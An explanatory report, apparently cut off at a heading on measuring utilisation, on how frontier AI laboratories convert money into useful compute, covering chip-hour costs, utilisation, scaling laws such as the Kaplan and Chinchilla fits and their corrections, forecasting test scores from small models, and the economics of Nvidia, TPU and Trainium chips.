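# Compute efficiency as a competitive and scientific advantage for frontier AI laboratories

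## What compute is and where a laboratory's compute goes

In the AI industry, compute means the computation a developer can use. People measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Training a model, running it for customers, and researching what to train next all take a great deal of compute. Developers plan around it because fitted formulas called scaling laws let them predict roughly how much a model will improve with more training compute.

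Compute efficiency is the capability or useful output a laboratory gets per unit of compute, or per dollar spent on it. Doubling it is worth about as much as doubling the supply of chips, which are scarce. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies' AI investment for the year was nearly $700 billion, and even this was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

### Operations, chips and training runs

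A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are vast collections of adjustable numbers, and training or running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding those numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, and the easily confused FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second.

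An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs lead the market, Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, roughly what a microwave oven uses, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who uses it. Laboratories disclose little, so many of the figures below are its estimates.)

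An H100 chip's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Laboratories use mixtures of chips, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure uses speeds from specification sheets and doesn't account for how much of the peak laboratories reach in practice.

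In a training run, thousands of chips together adjust a model's numbers until the model does well at what its developer is training it for. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a one followed by 26 zeros. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that later rounds of training count towards this threshold along with the original run.

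No chip works at its top speed the whole time, because it spends some of that time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this conversion:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

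At 35 percent utilisation, the top of the assumed range for pretraining, 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or some 9,200 years on one chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 33 days, at a cost of about $160 million if each chip-hour costs $2. At 15 percent, the bottom of the range, the same run would take 78 days and cost about $375 million. Frontier models, those among the most capable of their day, have already used far more compute than this. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That would take the same cluster more than five months even at 35 percent utilisation.

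### The laboratories

Five American laboratories probably have the most compute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and rents its chips from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic makes the Claude models and rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a stock-market listing, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes the Gemini models and runs mostly on TPUs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does its frontier work in its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of the rocket company SpaceX, trains its Grok models in the Colossus data centres in Memphis.

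Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what each had in use at the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
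| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are wide, and the order of the top two could easily be the other way round.

Four Chinese developers also recur in this report. DeepSeek is known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. MiniMax sells language and video models and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, listed there the same month and makes the GLM series. These companies are much poorer than OpenAI and Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of those two companies' combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But Chinese models can be only months behind in capability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that, on tests of cyber skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

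### From pretraining to serving

The first stage of training a model is pretraining. The model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

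In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software that can be tested automatically, and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to good scores. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which the model does piece by piece, and this uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu therefore assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining.

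Until recently, reinforcement learning used a small share of a laboratory's compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. It may keep growing faster than compute for other stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one formula to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. That finding is an extrapolation from the formula, and nobody trained models at every budget to check it.

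From here on, training compute means the total FLOP used for pretraining and reinforcement learning in the run or runs that produce one released model. A developer pays for it once for each model.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for customers. The model's parameters stay fixed, but every request uses computation, so the total compute needed grows with use. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of the company's compute went to serving and half to research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share.

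The remaining use, research, is the least visible from outside. It includes small and medium-scale experiments, failed runs, models that are never released, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by other models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which studies one stage of training, is a small example. Its experiments took over 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about $1.3 million at an August 2025 rental price of $3.30 an hour.

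Large laboratories spend far more on research compute than on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute (research and training compute) in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final runs of released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Zhipu. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so research's share of actual operations is probably somewhat lower than its share of spending.

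### Rival claims on the same chips

An H100 can do any of these jobs. Generating synthetic data, generating attempts for reinforcement learning and answering a customer are nearly the same operation on the chip, and differ in who wants the result. Researchers could therefore use the chips that now serve customers, and the next big training run will need chips that could otherwise do other work.

Laboratories inside larger companies also have to share compute with the company's other businesses. Google said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes serving Gemini to business customers and renting chips to other companies, among them Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google's own laboratory. Search, advertising and other products draw on the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) guesses that DeepMind got between a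 third and two thirds of Google's total. At Meta, the recommender system, which picks the posts and advertisements people see, may take half the company's AI compute.

SpaceX's stock-market filing gives an unusually explicit example of competition for compute. According to the filing, as quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), the company was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

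### A chain of conversions

Between a laboratory's bank account and anything useful stand four conversions, and each has its own rate.

A laboratory first turns money into chips or, more often, into hours on someone else's chips. A chip's price is a poor guide to how much computation a dollar buys. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The terms of purchase also affect how much a dollar buys. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that Anthropic swung to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The company mainly blamed compute it had bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

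Utilisation measures how much of the chips' capacity goes to useful operations. How much those operations improve the model depends on the method, meaning the design of the network, the choice of data and the training recipe. A new method that reaches the same result with half the operations has a compute multiplier of 2. A laboratory's effective compute is its actual compute times this multiplier, always relative to a stated older method.

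Last, the laboratory turns the model into useful work and revenue. The rate of this conversion depends on how cheaply the laboratory can serve the model and on what customers will pay, which it only partly controls. Usage of Anthropic's models rose in that quarter, but price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

Gains along the chain multiply. Suppose two laboratories each spend $120 million on a training run, using chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Laboratory A pays $2.40 per chip-hour and B pays $2.00.

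| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours bought | 50 million | 60 million | 1.2 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Useful operations (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| Compute multiplier of its method | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.6 |

B is ahead by 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.6. Adding up the separate gains of 20, 50 and 100 percent would suggest only 2.7. To match B by spending alone, A would need $432 million. No single one of B's advantages looks decisive, and a rival who discovered any one of them would still be well behind. The same arithmetic works against B if a later step goes badly: should its model earn half as much per unit of effective compute as A's, the lead shrinks to 1.8. (A factor of 3.6 in effective compute does not make a model 3.6 times as good, either. How much better it gets is a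 matter for the scaling laws.)

In practice the steps interfere with one another, which the multiplication ignores. For example, moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning lowers utilisation but may still be the right decision, because the fewer operations the hardware then performs each improve the model more. A laboratory that looked only at utilisation would reject the move even when it was right.

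### More compute, better use, better choices

People tend to conflate three advantages when they say that a laboratory is "ahead on compute": having more compute, getting more out of the compute it has, and using it for the right things.

Much of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Better chips therefore account for only a small part of the growth, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

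Better use of compute is clearest in serving. According to Epoch AI, the world's raw chip capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026, while its capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks over many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from serving more work with each operation the chips can nominally perform.

Whether a laboratory uses its compute on the right things is harder to see. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI judged it to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI the following May at agentic coding, where a model writes software over many steps on its own. Anthropic's methods may have been better, or DeepMind may have run its chips just as well but used more of them for other things, such as consumer products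 and basic research. Outsiders can't settle this with the figures they have, since even DeepMind's total is partly a guess.

The best use of a chip also depends on whose goals it serves. For a researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a chip that ranks advertisements is one less for research. For Meta's shareholders, it may be among the best-used chips in the company, since advertising brings in over $200 billion a year.

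## Scaling laws: predicting what more compute will buy

Scaling laws relate a model's pretraining loss to the model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the compute used. A laboratory can fit a scaling law to many small, cheap training runs, then use it to estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it.

### The formula

A pretraining run has two main dimensions: the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which software cuts text.) Together they fix the training compute, C, in FLOP:

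C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from a count of operations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). To process one token, the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The count leaves out some smaller computations, and it holds for dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

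At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss at that point is −ln(p). The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens each time.

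Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this formula for the loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it is still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it for a limited number of steps on limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from more than 400 training runs. L − E is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

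### What ten times the compute buys

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it, because a larger N leaves less compute for D. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute either way no longer lowers the loss. A line of calculus puts it where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. If the developer keeps to that split as the budget grows, the two penalties shrink in step, and the reducible loss follows a simple power of compute:

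L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the 2022 exponents, γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent (10^(−0.154) = 0.70), and twice the compute cuts it by about 10 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

Suppose a laboratory starts from a reducible loss of 0.25, roughly what the 2022 formula gives for Chinchilla:

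| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.25 | 1.94 | – |
| 10× | 0.18 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 100× | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000× | 0.09 | 1.78 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before. Because developers can predict these diminishing returns, they can spend a very large sum on a single run with some idea of the result.

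Multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, however much compute the developer starts with, which is why laboratories think in multiples. A laboratory with 20 percent more compute than its rival gets a reducible loss only about 3 percent lower. Laboratory B in the previous section's example, with 3.6 times the effective compute of Laboratory A, would get one about 18 percent lower. Saving a few percent of compute usefully reduces costs, but effective compute must at least double, through chips or methods, before the model is noticeably better.

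### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly with model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They also concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models, with the best model size growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach in models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

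Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, scoring 67.6 percent against 60.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

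Splitting compute better between model size and training data saved the most on the largest models, which are also the most expensive to train. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

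Hoffmann and colleagues put the disagreement down to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's set-up, changed one thing at a time and refitted the exponent for the best model size after each change:

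| Change | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and other settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88, which his team then adjusted to 0.73. The last row of the table returns to a constant learning rate, so lowering the rate, which Hoffmann's team thought essential, wasn't needed. The warm-up harmed the small runs because it was so long that a small model could use up its whole ideal budget of text before the learning rate had finished rising.

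Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found another distortion that is worst in small models. Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These make up a large part of a tiny model and almost none of a big one. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's way of counting to Chinchilla's formula, over Kaplan's range of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

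Chinchilla's numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a graph in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the 2022 authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The original margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had done fewer than 500.

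With the published 2022 values, the two sides of the optimum condition given earlier are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla's size and data, so the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, more than Chinchilla's designers had used. With the corrected values, both sides are about 0.028, and the formula agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's two other methods gave. With the corrected γ of 0.178, ten times the compute yields a gain of 34 percent instead of 30.

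Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, and stresses that 20 is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many customers has reason to train a smaller model for longer.

### Planning a large run from small ones

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, and cannot try out many settings on it. It learns what it can from a ladder of smaller models. The procedure, pieced together from the published studies, goes roughly like this:

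1. The team fixes the recipe, meaning the network design, the mix of data and the method of adjusting the parameters.
2. It trains small models under many settings of the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model sees before each adjustment), and fits a rule for how the best settings change with model size. Porian and colleagues fitted such rules on models of 5 to 108 million parameters.
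3. It chooses several compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each, giving the smaller models more text so that every run at that budget costs the same. Plotted against model size, the losses form a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
4. It fits a line through the bottoms of the valleys, on logarithmic scales, and extends it to the budget of the large run. This gives the model's size and the amount of text. A similar fit to the losses gives the loss to expect. For Chinchilla the extension was about 190-fold.
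5. It trains a medium-sized model that it left out of the fit, and checks the forecast against the result.
6. It starts the large run and compares the loss with the forecast as it goes. A run that drifts above the line probably has a fault.

Small runs take little compute because the best amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

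OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve relating loss L to compute C, L = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss, to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from it, the team used the curve to forecast the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve, though the report shows this only in a graph and gives no percentage error. The test was still stronger than most academic ones because the extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude.

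The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models that learn from particle collision data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The law predicted each of the five models' loss to within 1 percent.

### How the forecast goes wrong

The most common fault is probably poor tuning of the small runs. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they could see no scaling law. With 16 the results were too noisy to fit, with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated badly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent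 at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore worsens the small models' results most, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and leads the developer to expect too much from the large run.

Scaling laws are harder to use when the training data changes. The exponents seem fairly stable, and Hoffmann and colleagues got nearly the same ones from web pages and from computer code. But Lourie and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that two models with the same loss have the same capabilities only if they trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two network designs trained on the same data, but needs another measure to compare two data mixes. This matters because data is one of the things a laboratory most wants to improve.

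The trend can also bend, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their own results. The smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs gave somewhat different estimates of the best model size at high compute budgets. They left this curvature out of their formula and warned that the formula might still overestimate how large the best models should be.

Even when the trend is straight and the models are well tuned, noise in the fit makes predictions less certain the further they extend beyond the data. In a test by Lourie and colleagues, curves fitted to repeated samples of small runs agreed near the data and then fanned out, because each produced a different estimate of the irreducible loss. This affected their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm, two placements of a stabilising step in the network. Pre-norm did better at every size they trained. The extrapolated curves predicted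 that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The researchers couldn't tell from the curves which assumption was right, and they chose pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune.

The word "law" overstates what is known. A scaling law is a curve that was fitted to past runs and has kept fitting new ones within some range, and no theory guarantees that it will hold beyond that range. Theory doesn't supply the exponents either. Results for simpler cases suggested to Hoffmann and colleagues that α and β should be about one half, but they measured 0.34 and 0.28. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating such fits as "empirical diagnostics".

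The data also fit more than one formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no irreducible part, to C^(−0.050), and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies that omit the irreducible part get an exponent of about 0.05. Such a curve fits small models well, but if it is extrapolated far enough, the predicted loss falls toward zero, which Kaplan's team knew was impossible.

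The public evidence also covers a limited range of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than 100,000 times the largest of the nine budgets Hoffmann and colleagues used for their valley-shaped loss curves. The large laboratories presumably have private fits that reach much closer to the frontier, so this gap matters less for them than for outsiders.

### From loss to test scores

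Loss predicts a model's ability to do what customers pay for, such as writing a program or answering a question, less reliably than compute predicts loss. With the corrected formula, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), explained why scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than loss. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong answer on the list. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer 2 percent and the most likely wrong answer 1 percent, with the rest of the probability on text that isn't on the list. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, as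 a scaling law would predict, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For about 90 percent of the questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When they compared the probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong answers, only about 40 percent of the questions showed a correlation that strong, and scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the share further.

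A natural response is to forecast in two steps, as Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did for eight tests. They trained 16 small models, of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for a total of 1 percent of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. For each test they first used a formula of Hoffmann's type to forecast the loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a score. For the larger target, with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, the results were:

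| Test | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | −11.1 |

Across both targets, the forecasts for the first four tests were within about 2 points, and those for the other four were off by 6.9 on average. On the two ARC tests, the errors of the two steps added up because the first step forecast too high a loss and the second gave too low a score for that loss. The choice of tests also favoured the method, since the researchers had dropped two on which the small models' scores didn't rise steadily with size. The method is better at comparing models. On ARC-Challenge, its forecasts for both targets were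 10 or 11 points too low, so its error in the gap between them was less than a point. That may be accurate enough for a laboratory choosing between two designs.

A later Apple study, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), skips the middle step and fits the score Q directly to compute C, with the formula −log(Q) = A/C^α. The researchers trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that chance level counts as zero. On twelve tests, including mathematics and programming, the formula predicted the scores of larger models to within 2 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The direct method was more accurate than the two-step one on the same data.

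This looks like a clear improvement on Bhagia's ladder, but the test was much easier. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute in their fit, while Bhagia's larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest model on the ladder. OpenAI extrapolated even further for GPT-4, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

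Opinions differ on how general such successes are. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Held and colleagues gave MMLU to the same models in several formats and measured how much of the variation in loss on the answers was explained by compute. Compute explained 28 percent when the models had to pick a letter and 68 percent when they had to continue with the text of the answer. But the models scored much higher in the letter format, so a developer who chose the more predictable text format would have understated what they could do. A mixed format was nearly as predictable as the text format, with scores nearly as high as in the letter format.

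All these forecasts concern models fresh from pretraining, but customers use models that have been trained further. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score a developer can hope for after all the later stages, given a model's pretraining compute. They collected results for thousands of finished open models and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, placed so that 98 percent of models fell below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reached 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

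Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. They tested only the range of compute they had already observed, so the results don't show whether the curves hold beyond it. On four of the six tests the curve remained stable, to within 2 percentage points in the share of models below it. In mathematics the limit kept rising, with newer models exceeding the earlier curve without more pretraining compute. A laboratory that had planned from pretraining compute alone would have underestimated what its models could achieve in mathematics, because developers were finding ways to improve performance in the later stages of training.

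## Turning money into useful computation: chips, utilisation and serving

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much a given number of operations will improve a model. The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the price of chip time, the share of each chip's speed that the software uses, and the number format. The same three factors largely determine the cost of running the finished model for customers.

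### The price of a chip-hour

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, though owning is cheaper if a chip stays useful for long enough. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who would otherwise rent at $2 an hour therefore saves about $1.88 an hour, and recovers a purchase price of $34,000 after about 18,000 hours, or two years of continuous use. Paying for the server, the building and staff lengthens the payback period, after which running the chip costs very little.

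Chip owners risk the price of chip time falling after they buy. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) came to account for most new spending. In 2026 renters were the ones at risk, as Anthropic found when it had to buy compute at short notice.

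A laboratory can also save money by using chips other than Nvidia's. The Decoder, a news site, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that owning and running a TPUv7 costs Google about 44 percent less than a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. The alternatives are good enough for frontier work. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for both training and serving.

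For a direct comparison, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, served the same open model, Qwen3.5 397B, on three kinds of chip, using 8-bit numbers on all of them. At 20 tokens per second for each user, the results were:

| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7, at Google's own cost | $1.03 | 9,364 | $0.031 |
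| TPUv7, for an outside buyer | $1.21 | 9,364 | $0.036 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 8,903 | $0.054 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 | 8,925 | $0.070 |

(Ibarra and colleagues published the speeds and the $1.03 figure. The other costs follow from their ratios.) The three chips are almost equally fast here, so the TPU's advantage comes almost entirely from its lower price. That price is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and Google's engineers helped tune the TPU software. The test also left out some of Nvidia's strengths. The TPUv7 has no native support for 4-bit numbers, and a rack of GB300s running more advanced serving software had an advantage of about 30 percent in performance per dollar at mid-range response times.

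Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of these chips by the end of 2025 at an Indiana campus built for Anthropic. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for the chip on low cost per unit of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo it had about three quarters as much data-centre power at the end of the year. Cheaper chips may explain part of that gap, but so could growth late in the year.

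Running on several kinds of chip takes a lot of engineering because each kind needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models, is on its third design for TPU support, and Ibarra and colleagues report that tuning the first model for it took hundreds of engineering hours. A model's shape can also suit one chip and not another. SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel said, in an interview summarised by Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that DeepSeek had shaped its models to Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and that these models run badly on TPUs, although TPUs handle almost all of Anthropic's pretraining.

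A laboratory the size of Anthropic can afford the engineering needed to use more than one type of chip. One percent of its 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion would be $68 million, enough for a large team of kernel engineers. A small developer spends too little on compute to justify the same work. Having an alternative to Nvidia also helps in negotiations. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on Nvidia chips simply because TPUs existed.

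### Measuring utilisation

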